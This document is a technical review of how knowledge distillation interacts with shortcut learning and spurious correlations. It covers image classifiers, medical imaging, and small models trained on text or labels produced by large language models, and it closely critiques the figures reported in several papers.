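| Features, with the last layer copied | No | 71.4% | 89.0% |
| Outputs | Yes | 86.3% | 89.1% |
| Features, with the last layer copied | Yes | 87.5% | 89.5% |

On Waterbirds, copying the last layer without the extra weighting did much worse than ordinary output matching. With the weighting, the two approaches differ by only 1.2 points, about as much as the variation between runs. On CelebA, either the weighting or the copied layer alone gives nearly the full gain. The weighting therefore contributes at least as much as the copied layer.

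The size of the weight matters too. On Waterbirds, a weight of 5 gave 76.6%, and a weight of 20 gave 84.7%. A developer needs some validation images with known backgrounds to choose the weight.

Less skewed images can replace the weighting. When Lee and Lee matched the student's features to the teacher's on ImageNet photographs instead of the Waterbirds training set, the student's worst-group accuracy was 82.1%, about 11 points higher than with unweighted Waterbirds images. After the teacher was trained, this method used no background annotations, even for validation. ImageNet contains many kinds of objects and scenes, so a student that imitates the teacher's features on it probably has less opportunity to rely on the background instead of the bird. On CelebA, however, the student trained with ImageNet photographs reached 80.6%, 8 points lower than with unweighted CelebA images.

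### Guidance from inside the teacher

In *Preventing Shortcut Learning in Medical Image Analysis through Intermediate Layer Knowledge Distillation*, Boland, Tsaftaris and Dahdouh (2025) found that a student can keep the full label loss and still avoid most of a shortcut's effect if the teacher guides several of its layers. They trained the teacher on a shortcut-free fifth of a medical dataset and the student on the other images, to which they had added a shortcut such as a small square that usually accompanied one diagnosis.

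Each network had simple classifiers attached to several of its layers. The student had to match the teacher's class probabilities at these layers and at the output. Reliance on the shortcut was measured by comparing the share of diseased cases the model detected when the shortcut agreed with the diagnosis with the share it detected when the shortcut contradicted the diagnosis.

When a square matched the label in 95% of the chest X-rays, the difference in detection was 91 percentage points for an ordinarily trained ResNet-18, 9 for the distilled one, and 2 for a model trained on clean images. When the shortcut was faint noise over the whole image, distillation reduced the difference less, from 94 points to 37. Boland and colleagues also report that guiding the intermediate layers worked significantly better than guiding only the final layer.

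These students had the same baseline architecture as the label-only models, so size does not explain the improvement. But their teacher had learned from clean images, which the label-only models did not have. The experiment therefore shows the value of combining a small clean dataset with distillation, but provides little evidence about compressing a large teacher.

*What Mechanisms Does Knowledge Distillation Distill?* (Wu et al., 2023) tested a contrastive method and Jacobian matching, in which the student also copies how the teacher's output responds to small changes in the input. Both methods often brought students closer to their teachers on data with spurious correlations, although the transfer was imperfect.

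Raza, Tariq and Son (2026), in *Anti-Shortcut Distillation via Temporal Negative Knowledge Transfer*, use an early version of the teacher as an example of what to avoid. They assume that a network learns shortcuts early and gives them up later. For each image, they subtract the final teacher's features from the early teacher's:

$$\Delta h(x)=h_{\text{early}}(x)-h_{\text{final}}(x).$$

They then find the four directions that account for most of these differences and penalise the student when too much of its feature vector lies along them. Another loss term pulls the student towards the final teacher and away from the early one.

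The students' features pointed away from Δh, with a cosine similarity of −0.36 compared with 0.00 for ordinary distillation. This confirms that the loss had its intended effect, but not that the directions are shortcuts. The method can find only shortcuts that the teacher has stopped using. For example, if an ordinary Waterbirds teacher still relies on the background at the end of training, Δh would contain little information about the background.

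### An unreliable result on MultiNLI

Lee and Lee also report that distillation reduces worst-group accuracy on MultiNLI (MNLI) from 78.8% for a debiased BERT to 46.2% for DistilBERT. This is the largest drop they report, but the small models in that experiment had barely learned the task.

| Model | Average accuracy | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Debiased BERT teacher | 80.3% | 78.8% |
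| DistilBERT, ordinary training | 50.7% | 14.1% |
| DistilBERT debiased with group DRO | 50.7% | 47.5% |
| Student, half the weight on labels | 57.5% | 46.2% |
| Student, teacher's outputs alone | 57.3% | 51.0% |
| Student trained with DeTT | 74.8% | 70.2% |

DistilBERT normally does far better on MNLI. Du and colleagues measured 82.3% accuracy, and Gee and colleagues measured 80.1%, with 58.4% on the worst group. Gee and colleagues' ordinary DistilBERT was thus more accurate on its worst group than either student here that imitated a debiased teacher's outputs.

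The appendix does not explain the low scores. DistilBERT trained for ten epochs, twice as many as the teacher, and the learning rates that Lee and Lee tried include a standard one for such models. Model size is not the reason either, because the same DistilBERT reached 74.8% with DeTT. Something probably went wrong in training or evaluating the other small models, so these results are not good evidence about shortcuts and may greatly exaggerate DeTT's advantage on this task.

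### When the teacher is the weak point

Labels have the opposite effect when the teacher is wrong about some groups. *Teacher's pet* (Lukasik, Bhojanapalli and colleagues, 2021) studied this with ordinary teachers, treating each class as a group and comparing every student with the same network trained only on labels. In one ImageNet experiment, a ResNet-34 was distilled into another ResNet-34, with a weight of only 0.2 on the teacher's outputs in the loss. The student's average accuracy was 0.4 points higher than that of the label-only network, but its accuracy on the ten worst classes was 2.6 points lower.

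On CIFAR-100, with the same number of images in each class, distillation raised accuracy on the worst class by 3.3 points. Researchers then removed images until the most common class had 100 times as many as the rarest. Distillation still raised average accuracy, from 43.2% to 45.4%, but it lowered accuracy on the ten worst classes from 2.3% to 0.9%.

On the skewed CIFAR-100 data, the teacher was often confident and wrong about new images from the hardest classes. The student copied this confidence and was generally even less accurate than the teacher on those classes. Rare classes are not shortcuts, because they involve no spurious feature, but a teacher that uses a shortcut is also confident and wrong on a particular group, so its students may exaggerate its errors in the same way. *What's Left After Distillation?* (2024) also reports that distillation affects some classes more than others,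 and treats this as a reason for caution in sensitive uses.

In *Teacher's pet*, Lukasik and colleagues distilled a model that predicts whether someone earns at least $50,000 a year. They highlight a 5.9-point drop in accuracy for Asian men, but their appendix shows that the drop applies only to those with lower incomes. For Asian men with higher incomes, accuracy rose by 19.6 points. The student had become more likely to predict a high income, so part of the apparent harm comes from a change in the kind of error it makes.

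Their remedy gives each class its own teacher weight. With K classes, the weight for class y is

$$\alpha_y=\max\left(0,\ \mathbb{E}_{x|y}\left[p_y(x)-\frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{j\ne y}p_j(x)\right]\right),$$

where p is the teacher's probability, measured on labelled images that the teacher did not train on. The student relies on the teacher for classes that the teacher predicts well and on the labels for the others. On the skewed CIFAR-100 data, this raised average accuracy to 48.6% and accuracy on the ten worst classes to 4.2%, better than either labels alone or ordinary distillation.

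The same principle can explain why training on labels hurt the student models in Lee and Lee. With two classes, the formula for the teacher's weight reduces to 2p − 1, where p is the teacher's average probability for the correct label. If the formula were applied to groups instead of classes, a debiased teacher that is about 90% confident in the right answer on all four Waterbirds groups would get substantial weight. An ordinary teacher whose average probability for the correct label is below 50% on waterbirds on land would get a weight of zero for that group, and the student would learn from the labels there. Applying the formula by group would require group annotations.

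### A broader comparison of debiasing methods

In *Do Students Debias Like Teachers?*, Cheng, Agarwal and Amiri (2025) tested many more models to see whether distillation preserves the effect of debiasing. They applied ordinary training and eight debiasing methods, some for text and some for images, to five sizes each of BERT, T5, ResNet and ViT. The text datasets were MNLI and Quora Question Pairs, with HANS and PAWS as their respective challenge sets. The image datasets were Waterbirds and CelebA, for which they measured worst-group accuracy instead of challenge accuracy.

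For each debiasing method, they trained a large and a small model without distillation. They then trained another small model with the same method while it also imitated the large model's outputs. The baseline, the small model trained without distillation, is therefore already debiased in most cases, so it corresponds to Lee and Lee's small group DRO model rather than their label-only baseline.

Students did worse than their teachers on both ordinary and challenge data, so distillation did not fully preserve the teachers' robustness. On the text datasets, students generally scored 0 to 5 points lower than their teachers on challenge data. Distillation also made little difference to small models that were already being trained with a debiasing method, since the distilled and undistilled versions usually scored within a point of each other on that data.

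Cheng and colleagues conclude that undistilled models are less biased, because the accuracy of these models drops less between ordinary and challenge data. On text, the drop is smaller mostly because they do worse on ordinary data, so it does not mean they handle the shortcut better.

The evidence that distillation is a disadvantage is more convincing for small image models. The smallest networks had higher worst-group accuracy when trained without a teacher than when distilled, and the gap varied with the teacher's size.

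| Size of teacher | Lead of the smallest undistilled image models |
|---|---|
| Tiny (same size as the student) | 0.5 points |
| Small | 1.6 points |
| Medium | 3.3 points |
| Base | 7.5 points |
| Large | 1.9 points |

A larger teacher therefore did not reliably produce a more robust student. Teachers and students of similar size also agreed more often and differed less in accuracy. Part of this pattern is unavoidable, because a much larger teacher is usually more accurate, which leaves more room for a gap between it and the student. Comparing students with undistilled models avoids this problem, and in that comparison the smallest image students still did best with a teacher of their own size.

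On ordinary data, the internal features in the student's layers resembled those in the teacher's corresponding layers. On challenge data, the early layers still matched, but the middle and later ones diverged. Students sometimes answered correctly where their teachers were wrong. An abstract of an earlier version of *Do Students Debias Like Teachers?* described the overall result more cautiously, saying that the effect depends on the debiasing method, the relative sizes of the models and the amount of training data.

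### Three remedies and a puzzling column

Cheng and colleagues tried three ways to bring students closer to their teachers. The first was better data: filtered synthetic examples for text, and equal group sizes for images. The second was stepwise distillation, which passes the teacher's knowledge through successively smaller models. The third was to start the student with parameters from the teacher's first layers. The table shows how far students fell behind their teachers, in percentage points. The last column is the difference between the two accuracy columns.

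| Method | Ordinary accuracy | Challenge accuracy | "Spurious gap", as published | Challenge loss minus ordinary loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary distillation | 5.1 | 7.3 | 12.7 | 2.2 |
| Better data | 2.3 | 5.4 | 8.2 | 3.1 |
| Stepwise distillation | 3.6 | 5.9 | 9.9 | 2.3 |
| Starting from teacher weights | 4.7 | 6.5 | 11.5 | 1.8 |

The paper defines the spurious gap as ordinary accuracy minus challenge accuracy. If students lose 5.1 points of ordinary accuracy and 7.3 points of challenge accuracy, their gap should be 2.2 points larger than the teacher's, not 12.7. The published values are close to the sum of the two losses.

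The paper does not explain the calculation, but its comparison of distilled and undistilled models offers a clue. In that comparison, ordinary distillation has differences of 1.4 and 0.7 points and a spurious gap of 2.2, which is also about their sum. Adding can be correct there because distilled models did better on ordinary data and slightly worse on challenge data, so the differences have opposite signs and subtracting one from the other adds their sizes. Teachers beat students on both kinds of data, so adding the teacher-student differences would be a mistake.

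Averaging absolute differences over many models cannot explain the 12.7 either, because that average could not exceed about 12.4, the sum of the other two columns. The 12.7 column may cover different models or tests, or it may contain an error.

By the paper's own definition, better data appears to increase the difference in spurious gap from 2.2 points to 3.1, rather than reduce it from 12.7 to 8.2. Challenge accuracy is a safer guide. The students' loss in challenge accuracy falls from 7.3 points to 5.4 with better data, 5.9 with stepwise distillation and 6.5 with teacher weights.

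These improvements are measured against a teacher that was also trained on the better data, so the gap between teacher and student could shrink because the student improved or because the teacher got worse. With better data, the distilled and undistilled models differed by only 0.2 points on challenge data, which suggests that distillation contributed almost nothing.

Stepwise distillation through a series of shrinking models may make imitation easier at each step, but each step may also reduce accuracy on rare groups. When Lukasik and colleagues repeatedly used a student as the next teacher on the skewed CIFAR-100 data, accuracy on the ten worst classes fell from 3.0% without distillation to 0.9% after one round and 0% after two. All their models were the same size and trained without debiasing, so repeated copying could only pass on or exaggerate the first teacher's errors.

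### How far the two studies disagree

Lee and Lee found gains of up to 51 points from distillation, while Cheng and colleagues found almost none. The results mostly agree when both are compared with a debiased small model. Lee and Lee's students trained on their teachers' outputs alone scored 3.8 points higher than that model on Waterbirds, 2.0 lower on CelebA and 3.3 lower on toxic comments. Excluding the unreliable MNLI results, the average is a loss of half a point, close to what Cheng and colleagues found.

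DeTT beats this baseline by 6.4 points on Waterbirds and 3.1 on CelebA but is 2.3 points worse on toxic comments. Cheng and colleagues mainly tested output matching, so their results do not rule out gains from matching features and giving extra weight to likely counterexamples.

Their students were also trained to avoid shortcuts and imitate the teacher at the same time, and these two objectives may conflict. The product-of-experts method, for example, weakens the training signal from pairs that a shortcut can solve, but imitating the teacher's outputs on every pair makes that signal strong again. Lee and Lee's students had no separate debiasing objective, so the teacher was their main source of robustness and could help them more.

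The label weight could explain some of the remaining difference. Lee and Lee varied it with the teacher and student fixed, but tried only two values and one pair of networks per task. On Waterbirds, the change moved their student from 13 points below the directly debiased model to almost 4 points above it, so an average over many models could easily hide settings in which distillation helps.

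## Extracting a specialist from a general image model with flawed data

A large general image model recognises far more than most applications need. Subtask distillation transfers only the needed knowledge to a small student network. For example, a developer who wants a phone app for five kinds of bird could distil just those five classes from a model trained on all 1,000 classes of ImageNet. The student learns from the developer's own pictures. The general model never trained on those pictures, so it has had no chance to learn a shortcut found only in them. *Investigating the Robustness of Subtask Distillation under Spurious Correlation* (Chormai, Müller and Montavon, 2026) tests what happens when the student's pictures contain such a shortcut.

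### Wading birds with a digit in the corner

The five classes were spoonbill, flamingo, crane, limpkin and bustard. Chormai and colleagues pasted a handwritten digit into an upper corner of some pictures, where it covered a sixteenth of the image. In training, the digit identified the class, so a spoonbill got a 0, a flamingo a 1, and so on. In the test pictures, the digits were random. They added digits to 0%, 50% or 100% of the pictures in both sets.

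The experiments used three teacher-student pairs. A ResNet-18 was distilled into a narrower version of itself, a Wide ResNet-101 into MobileNetV4, a network designed for phones, and the vision transformer ViT-B/16 into EfficientFormerV2, a compact transformer. The students learned from the teacher's probabilities for the five classes, with no separate loss on the labels.

Four of the five distillation methods also matched the student's internal features to the teacher's. Attention transfer (AT) trains the student's features to be strongest in the same parts of the picture as the teacher's. VID makes the student's features as informative as possible about the teacher's, and VKD matches the features through a restricted linear map. The fifth method, SubDistill, is designed for subtasks. The table gives test accuracy, averaged over three runs for the students.

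| Teacher and student | Pictures with digits | Teacher | Outputs only | AT | VID | VKD | SubDistill |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 → narrow ResNet-18 | 0% | 98.0% | 90.8% | 91.3% | 92.3% | 92.0% | 93.6% |
| | 50% | 97.6% | 83.9% | 86.9% | 91.6% | 89.1% | 91.7% |
| | 100% | 97.2% | 45.6% | 52.0% | 61.6% | 57.2% | 86.4% |
| Wide ResNet-101 → MobileNetV4 | 0% | 98.4% | 90.0% | 91.3% | 90.5% | 91.1% | 96.8% |
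| | 50% | 98.0% | 62.7% | 63.3% | 67.1% | 75.1% | 92.7% |
| | 100% | 98.4% | 32.0% | 29.3% | 28.4% | 30.7% | 66.9% |
| ViT-B/16 → EfficientFormerV2 | 0% | 99.6% | 91.9% | 93.3% | 94.0% | 95.7% | 96.4% |
| | 50% | 99.6% | 72.7% | 73.3% | 76.8% | 73.7% | 92.1% |
| | 100% | 99.6% | 24.0% | 24.3% | 28.1% | 28.5% | 58.3% |

The digits barely affected the teachers. With digits on every picture, the transformer student trained on outputs scored 24.0%, while a student that named the bird by the digit alone would score 20%, the same as guessing. The teacher's answers were almost all correct, but without counterexamples, the student could match them equally well using the digit or the bird.

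The results at 50% understate the damage, because half of those test pictures have no digit. If the transformer student trained on outputs was still 91.9% accurate on that half, it was about 54% accurate on the pictures with a digit. The same calculation gives about 88% for SubDistill.

SubDistill beat output matching by 3 to 7 points without digits and by 34 to 41 points with digits on every picture, so its better general accuracy cannot explain most of the larger lead. Its transformer student still lost 38 points when digits were added.

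### How SubDistill works

SubDistill comes from an earlier paper, *Distilling Lightweight Domain Experts from Large ML Models by Identifying Relevant Subspaces* (Chormai, Hashemi and colleagues, 2026). The developer pairs four layers of the teacher with four of the student. At each of those teacher layers, the method selects the part of the features that matters for telling the birds apart.

To do this, it calculates the teacher's margin for each picture, which is the log of the ratio between the probabilities of its two most likely classes:

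$$\Delta = \log\frac{p_{\text{first}}}{p_{\text{second}}}.$$

Let a be the layer's activations minus their average, and c the sensitivity of the margin to each activation. Multiplying an activation by its sensitivity gives its approximate contribution to the margin. The method selects K perpendicular directions, the columns of a matrix U, that capture as much of this contribution as possible:

$$\max_U\ \mathbb{E}\left[(U^\top a)\cdot(U^\top c)\right] + \text{stabilising terms}.$$

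K is the number of features in the student's layer. Suppose one teacher feature responds to the bird's bill, with an activation of 1 and a sensitivity of 2, and another responds to the pasted digit, with an activation of 5 and a sensitivity of 0. Their contributions are 2 and 0, so the main term is larger for the bill even though the digit produces the larger activation. The stabilising terms also increase with activation and sensitivity separately, so a strong digit feature may still be included.

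The student then trains to reproduce the selected part of the teacher's features, by minimising

$$\mathbb{E}\left\lVert V(a_S-\mu_S)-U^\top(a_T-\mu_T)\right\rVert^2,$$

where the μ's are average activations and V is a matrix that can rotate or reflect the student's features but not stretch them. With an unrestricted matrix, the student could represent the bird very faintly and rely on the matrix to amplify it. SubDistill scales this loss so that every layer counts equally and adds it to the usual loss on the outputs.

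Internal features can help because they vary much more within a class than the outputs do. The teacher gives nearly the same probabilities for most flamingos, so a student that reads the digit can reproduce them almost perfectly. The teacher's internal features also reflect the bird's pose, size and plumage, which the digit does not reveal. If t is the teacher's target at some layer and y is the class, a student that knows only the class cannot reduce the squared error below

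$$\mathbb{E}\left\lVert t-\mathbb{E}[t\mid y]\right\rVert^2,$$

which is the variation within classes. If differences between classes made up 40% of the total variation, the digit could remove at most 40% of this loss. The student would have to use the rest of the picture to reduce the other 60%.

### Why the other feature-matching methods did worse

This argument also applies to the other three feature-matching methods, but with digits on every picture they did little better than output matching for the two harder pairs. With MobileNetV4 they did slightly worse. Constraining internal features is evidently not enough unless the student learns to match them.

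One reason may be that centring, which subtracts the student's average activation, helps the student learn about the bird before it comes to rely on the digit. When Chormai and colleagues removed this step in the original SubDistill paper's experiments on clean pictures, accuracy fell from 96.8% to 93.3% on wading birds and from 60.9% to 47.7% on a group of classes showing people. Without centring, the average creates one very strong direction in the features, and gradient descent learns the remaining directions slowly.

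Selecting directions by relevance mattered less. When the researchers instead used the directions in which the teacher's features varied most, accuracy on wading birds was 96.5%, and accuracy on domestic cats rose from 73.1% to 75.1%. Relevance could matter more when a digit adds variation unrelated to the bird. Neither paper repeated these tests with digits, so it is unclear which part of SubDistill provides the robustness.

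The original paper also reports results for students trained on less data, which indicates whether pictures with digits are worth keeping. With MobileNetV4, output matching reached 77.1% on a quarter of the clean pictures and 84.9% on half of them, but 62.7% on the full set with digits on half the pictures. A developer matching only outputs would therefore probably do better to discard the contaminated pictures. SubDistill reached 91.2%, 95.1% and 92.7% in the same three cases, so the contaminated pictures did little harm. The comparison is approximate, because half the test pictures for the students trained on contaminated data also had digits.

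### Which part of the picture each student uses

A score near 20% could come from guessing or from following the digit. To distinguish these, Chormai and colleagues divided each picture into a grid of 16 patches and measured how much the student's output f changed when they replaced patch p:

$$R_p(x)=f(x)-f(x_{\setminus p}).$$

The digit was replaced with one from another class, and any other patch was filled with a uniform average colour. A large positive value means the patch supported the prediction.

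Students trained on pictures without digits relied mainly on the bird. When every training picture had digits, the students taught by output matching and by VID relied mainly on the corner, while the SubDistill student still used the bird. Of these three, only the SubDistill student had patch scores that correlated positively with the teacher's.

The test somewhat exaggerates the digit's importance relative to the bird's, because a different digit is evidence for another class, while a blank patch only removes evidence. A bird also usually covers several patches. The exaggeration does not affect the comparison between students, because the test used the same replacements for all of them.

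A map of the ResNet students' internal features showed the same pattern. The student trained on outputs grouped pictures by digit, while the SubDistill student and the teacher grouped them by bird.

### The missing label-only baseline

The study compares students with one another and with their teachers, but not with a small network trained on the labels, so it cannot show whether distillation beats ordinary training. When every picture has a digit, a network trained only on labels could classify by the digit and ignore the bird, so SubDistill would probably do better. The outcome is less clear when 0% or 50% of pictures have one. A practical alternative would be to fine-tune a small network already pretrained on ImageNet, which would start with useful features for birds.

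The researchers used validation pictures with random digits to choose the weight of the feature loss and when to stop training. All five methods had this advantage, but a developer unaware of the shortcut could not build such a validation set. A natural cue, such as water behind a bird, may also be harder to separate from the intended feature than the digit, which is artificial and always in the same place.

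Boland and colleagues' medical experiments do include a label-only baseline. In the results below, the shortcut accompanied the diagnosis in every training X-ray. The AUC is the probability that the model ranks a diseased case above a healthy one, so random guessing gives 0.5. The difference in detection again measures reliance on the shortcut.

| Training | AUC, fixed square | Difference in detection, fixed square | AUC, faint noise | Difference in detection, faint noise |
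|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labels only | 0.53 | 100 points | 0.49 | 100 points |
| Labels and teacher's outputs | 0.64 | 66 points | 0.61 | 83 points |
| Labels, outputs and five inner layers | 0.75 | 8 points | 0.69 | 38 points |

Matching only the teacher's outputs left most of the difference in detection. Guidance at the inner layers helped less when the teacher had not been trained on the task. When the researchers replaced their specialist teacher with a network trained only on ImageNet, the AUC for the fixed square was 0.66. Discouraging confident predictions at the inner layers, without a teacher, gave 0.68. ImageNet contains images of flamingos but not of collapsed lungs, so the wading-bird results may not carry over to subjects outside the general model's training.

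### Matching the teacher's explanations

Another way to transfer a teacher's reasons is to train the student on heatmaps that show which pixels led to each prediction. Bassi, Cavalli and Decherchi (2024), in *Explanation is All You Need in Distillation*, did this with layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP). LRP takes the network's score for one class and divides it among the neurons that contributed to it, working backwards through the layers until every pixel has a share. If g is the heatmap, the student minimises

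$$\frac{\lVert g_T-g_S\rVert_1}{\sqrt{\lVert g_T\rVert_1\,\lVert g_S\rVert_1}},$$

averaged over several image resolutions. Half the time the heatmap explains the teacher's preferred class, and otherwise it explains another class, so the student also learns why the teacher rejects an answer.

Bassi and colleagues tested this on three datasets in which every training image contained a shortcut. The first had handwritten digits with a different colour for each digit, the second had dogs of two breeds with a different kind of tie for each breed, and the third had objects pasted onto a particular kind of background for each class. The table compares accuracy when the shortcut matches the correct class, as in training, and when it points to a different class.

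| Training | Digits, same cue | Digits, misleading cue | Dogs, same cue | Dogs, misleading cue | Objects, same cue | Objects, misleading cue |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labels only | 100% | 0.2% | 92.1% | 62.4% | 73.4% | 9.8% |
| Teacher's outputs | 100% | 87.3% | 86.1% | 75.2% | 84.7% | 52.4% |
| Teacher's features | 99.9% | 85.1% | 51.5% | 53.5% | 80.3% | 65.2% |
| LRP heatmaps | 99.2% | 98.3% | 79.2% | 77.2% | 73.6% | 69.2% |
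| Teacher | 98.6% | 98.7% | 96.0% | 96.0% | 71.4% | 71.4% |

Heatmap matching nearly eliminated the colour shortcut. Unlike the wading-bird study, this one used images that still contained the shortcut to tune its distillation settings, so the students' results did not depend on unbiased data.

Output matching also did far better on the coloured digits than on the wading birds. The digit dataset has 48,000 training images, several times as many as ImageNet has of the five birds, so the student had more chances to learn from small differences in the teacher's confidence. But when the researchers cut the learning rate to a tenth, the gap between the same and misleading colours grew from 12.7 points to 37.5 for output matching, while it stayed at about 1 point for heatmap matching. This fits the theory that outputs give only a weak signal for the intended feature, so a student needs longer to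 learn it.

The dog results are less conclusive. The test set has only 101 pictures, so each score has a standard error of about four points, and the scores for outputs and heatmaps do not clearly differ. The label-only network also trained for only 200 epochs, while the distilled students trained for 20,000. The teacher here was CLIP, the general model trained on images and text, and the student's last layer also learned from CLIP's outputs. For the other two datasets, the student received a frozen copy of the teacher's last layer, as in Lee and Lee's method, and learned only from heatmaps.

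In the object experiment, the teacher and student had the same architecture and the student began with the teacher's parameters, so the experiment did not test compression. The teacher received each object with noise in place of the background, while the student received the full picture. Copying the parameters alone was not enough, since the teacher scored only about 15% on pictures with their backgrounds.

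A coarser kind of heatmap helped much less in *Good Teachers Explain* (Parchami-Araghi, Böhle and colleagues, 2024). The researchers kept the usual loss on the teacher's outputs and added a term that rewards the student when its heatmap for the teacher's predicted class resembles the teacher's. They made the heatmaps with Grad-CAM, which uses features from late in the network instead of tracing a prediction back to individual pixels. They trained four kinds of student on a version of Waterbirds in which bird and background always match, then tested them on birds with the opposite background.

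Students trained on outputs alone scored 20.5% to 27.5%, and those also trained on heatmaps scored 32.2% to 37.8%. Guessing would give 50%, so even the better students followed the background more often than the bird. Their ResNet-50 teacher had been trained to focus on the bird, but it itself scored only 61.2% on mismatched pictures, against 99.0% on matched ones.

### Using an early version of the teacher as a warning

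Anti-Shortcut Distillation, with which Raza and colleagues push a student away from an early version of its teacher, does not need a teacher that was specially trained to avoid a shortcut. The early version is the teacher after 15% of its training. For each image, let s_final and s_early be the similarity of the student's features to those of the finished and the early teacher. One part of the loss is

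$$-\log\frac{e^{s_{\text{final}}/\tau}}{e^{s_{\text{final}}/\tau}+e^{s_{\text{early}}/\tau}+\sum_j e^{s_j/\tau}},$$

where the s_j are similarities to the finished teacher's features for other images and τ is 0.07. For a ResNet-18 student, the average similarities were 0.90 to the finished teacher and 0.61 to the early one. At those values the first exponential is about 63 times the second, so there is little further pressure to move away from the early teacher. The method adds the penalty on supposed shortcut directions described earlier, and the student also trains on the labels and on the finished teacher's outputs.

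The method had higher ordinary accuracy than output matching on 12 of 13 pairs of networks. For a MobileNetV2 on 100 ImageNet classes, accuracy was 80.2% with labels only, 82.4% with output matching and 83.2% with the full method. Most of the gain over labels only therefore came from output matching.

These scores do not show that the student avoided shortcuts. Raza and colleagues also tested six pairs on blurred, noisy and otherwise corrupted images, where the method had the lowest error on three pairs but did worse than output matching on one. They note that corruption alone is not a test of shortcuts. A more relevant test changed the texture of the images, because networks often rely on texture instead of shape. The ResNet-18 student scored 49.1%, and output matching scored 48.1%. Both lost more than 30 points, so if texture was a shortcut, the method did very little to remove it.

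The evidence that the early teacher matters is also limited. In the comparison meant to isolate its effect, the alternative has the same listed scores as ordinary distillation, so the comparison does not separate the early teacher's effect from that of the method's other additions. Taking the early teacher from a different point in training changed the ResNet-18 student's accuracy by up to 0.4 points, more than the method's 0.3-point gain over output matching.

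Raza and colleagues acknowledge that severely compressed students may still need low-level cues because they lack the capacity to replace them with better ones. Their evidence is ResNet-8×4, which has a sixth of its teacher's parameters. It scored 71.9% with labels only, 73.3% with output matching and 73.1% with their method. The 0.2-point drop from output matching is barely larger than the variation between runs. Imitating an early teacher reduced this student's errors on corrupted images, but increased them for the other five pairs. That supports the explanation, but small size alone cannot be the reason, because the method improved the ordinary accuracy of two students with even fewer parameters, WRN-16-2 and WRN-40-1.

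## Small models trained on text written by large language models

A developer who can only query a large language model can still distil it by fine-tuning a small model on text the large one writes. This text can be new training examples, labels for existing examples, or worked reasoning that ends in an answer. Generated examples may contain words that give away the label, the large model may mislabel the few counterexamples in a skewed dataset, and the small model may learn to write reasoning that has no effect on its answer.

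### Give-away words in generated examples

Language models can leave stronger clues to the label in inference data than crowd workers do. Grace Proebsting and Adam Poliak gave three models the instructions SNLI's crowd workers had received, and had each write hypotheses for a third of SNLI's training premises. The table, from *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference*, gives the accuracy of classifiers they trained and tested on the hypotheses alone. The last column gives the share of 300 sampled pairs whose labels Proebsting and Poliak agreed with.

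| Writer of the hypotheses | BERT, hypothesis only | Simple word-based classifier | Labels judged correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crowd workers (SNLI) | 72% | 64% | 92.7% |
| Mistral 7B | 86% | 80% | 83.7% |
| Llama 2, 70B | 91% | 85% | 89.7% |
| GPT-4 | 96% | 92% | 94.3% |

GPT-4's pairs had the most accurate labels and also the strongest clues, so a developer who checks only the labels would miss the problem.

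The models reuse the same words much more than people do. By the counts in *Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Text* (Proebsting and Poliak, 2025), a longer version of the study, "swimming" appears in about a third of GPT-4's contradictions, while "sleeping", the most common give-away word in the human-written ones, appears in about 3%. With only ten words as features, the simple classifier scored above 60% on each model's hypotheses but barely beat guessing on the human-written ones in SNLI.

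These figures are for unfiltered output. Proebsting and Poliak also did not train a student on the full sentence pairs, so the results don't show whether a small model trained on GPT-4's pairs would use the clues more than the same model trained on SNLI.

Stacey and Rei come closer to that comparison. They trained a BERT of 4.4 million parameters on SNLI's human-written pairs, with and without about 48,000 extra pairs that GPT-3 had written and labelled. The extra pairs lowered the model's accuracy on MNLI from 54.2% to 45.6%, while its accuracy on SNLI stayed at 78%. They attribute the drop to unreliable labels. When probabilities from a fine-tuned BERT-base replaced GPT-3's labels, the student scored 57.2% on MNLI, compared with 55.8% for ordinary distillation. Neither use of the extra pairs changed accuracy on the hard part of SNLI by more than 0.3 points, so there is no sign that the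 generated text made the student rely more on clues in the hypothesis.

### Generated counterexamples

A large model can also write examples in which a known clue points to the wrong label. In *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in NLI via LLM-Synthesized Counterfactuals and Dynamic Balanced Sampling*, Román Jaimes (2025) first searched SNLI for two-word phrases that predict a label, such as "nobody is", which always accompanied a contradiction. GPT-5 mini then edited the premises of pairs containing such phrases so that the unchanged hypothesis needed a different label. For example, moving the boys' trampoline inside in the premise makes the hypothesis "The boys are outside" false. Two models checked the edits, and the method kept only those both approved.

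Each hypothesis now appears with two labels, so a model cannot infer the label from the hypothesis alone. Román Jaimes took an ELECTRA-Small model (a compact BERT-type model) already trained on SNLI and trained it further on 14,631 of these edited pairs and their originals. Each epoch also included an equal amount of randomly chosen SNLI data to keep the model from forgetting the ordinary task.

The model labelled both the original and the edited pair correctly in 81.0% of cases, up from 63.5%, while its SNLI accuracy fell by one point to 88.4%. A model that ignored the premise would never label both correctly, because it would give both pairs the same answer. The original model was therefore already using the premise much of the time.

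The comparison with a same-size model trained on human data is fair. However, the 468 test cases came from the same generator as the training cases, so some of the gain may come from learning how GPT-5 mini edits premises. Testing the model on human-written counterexamples would help settle this.

Stacey and Rei targeted the word-overlap shortcut with only 4,695 generated pairs. GPT-3 wrote a sentence containing a conjunction, then a second sentence from the shuffled words of the first. A RoBERTa-large teacher supplied the probabilities, and training on the pairs raised the HANS accuracy of a DistilRoBERTa student. The theory of distillation suggests this use of unlabelled counterexamples with answers from a reliable teacher.

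In *DISCO* (2022), GPT-3 writes the edits, and a teacher model fine-tuned for natural language inference filters them by whether its own prediction changes to the new label. If the teacher relies on a shortcut, its prediction may not change on a true counterexample, and the filter would then discard the most useful data.

### Teacher labels on skewed data

Relabelling a dataset leaves its text unchanged, so even perfect labels preserve its spurious correlations. Wrong labels can strengthen them. McCoy and colleagues counted about 8 MNLI pairs that support the word-overlap rule for every 1 that contradicts it. If a teacher mistakenly labelled half of the contradicting pairs as entailment, the ratio would rise to more than 17 to 1.

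Lu and Smith (2025), in *Feeding LLM Annotations to BERT Classifiers at Your Own Risk*, measured how training on labels from large language models affects a classifier's overall performance. They fine-tuned RoBERTa-base five times on each of four datasets, using either the dataset's own labels or labels from a Qwen2.5 model with 3 or 7 billion parameters. On film reviews, the source of the labels changed scores by less than a point. On a skewed set of hateful and offensive tweets, the 7B model's labels reduced accuracy from 91.1% to 83.9%. Macro-F1, a score that counts rare and common classes equally, fell much further, from 75.2 to 56.5. Both Qwen2.5 and the RoBERTa model trained on its labels did badly on rare classes.

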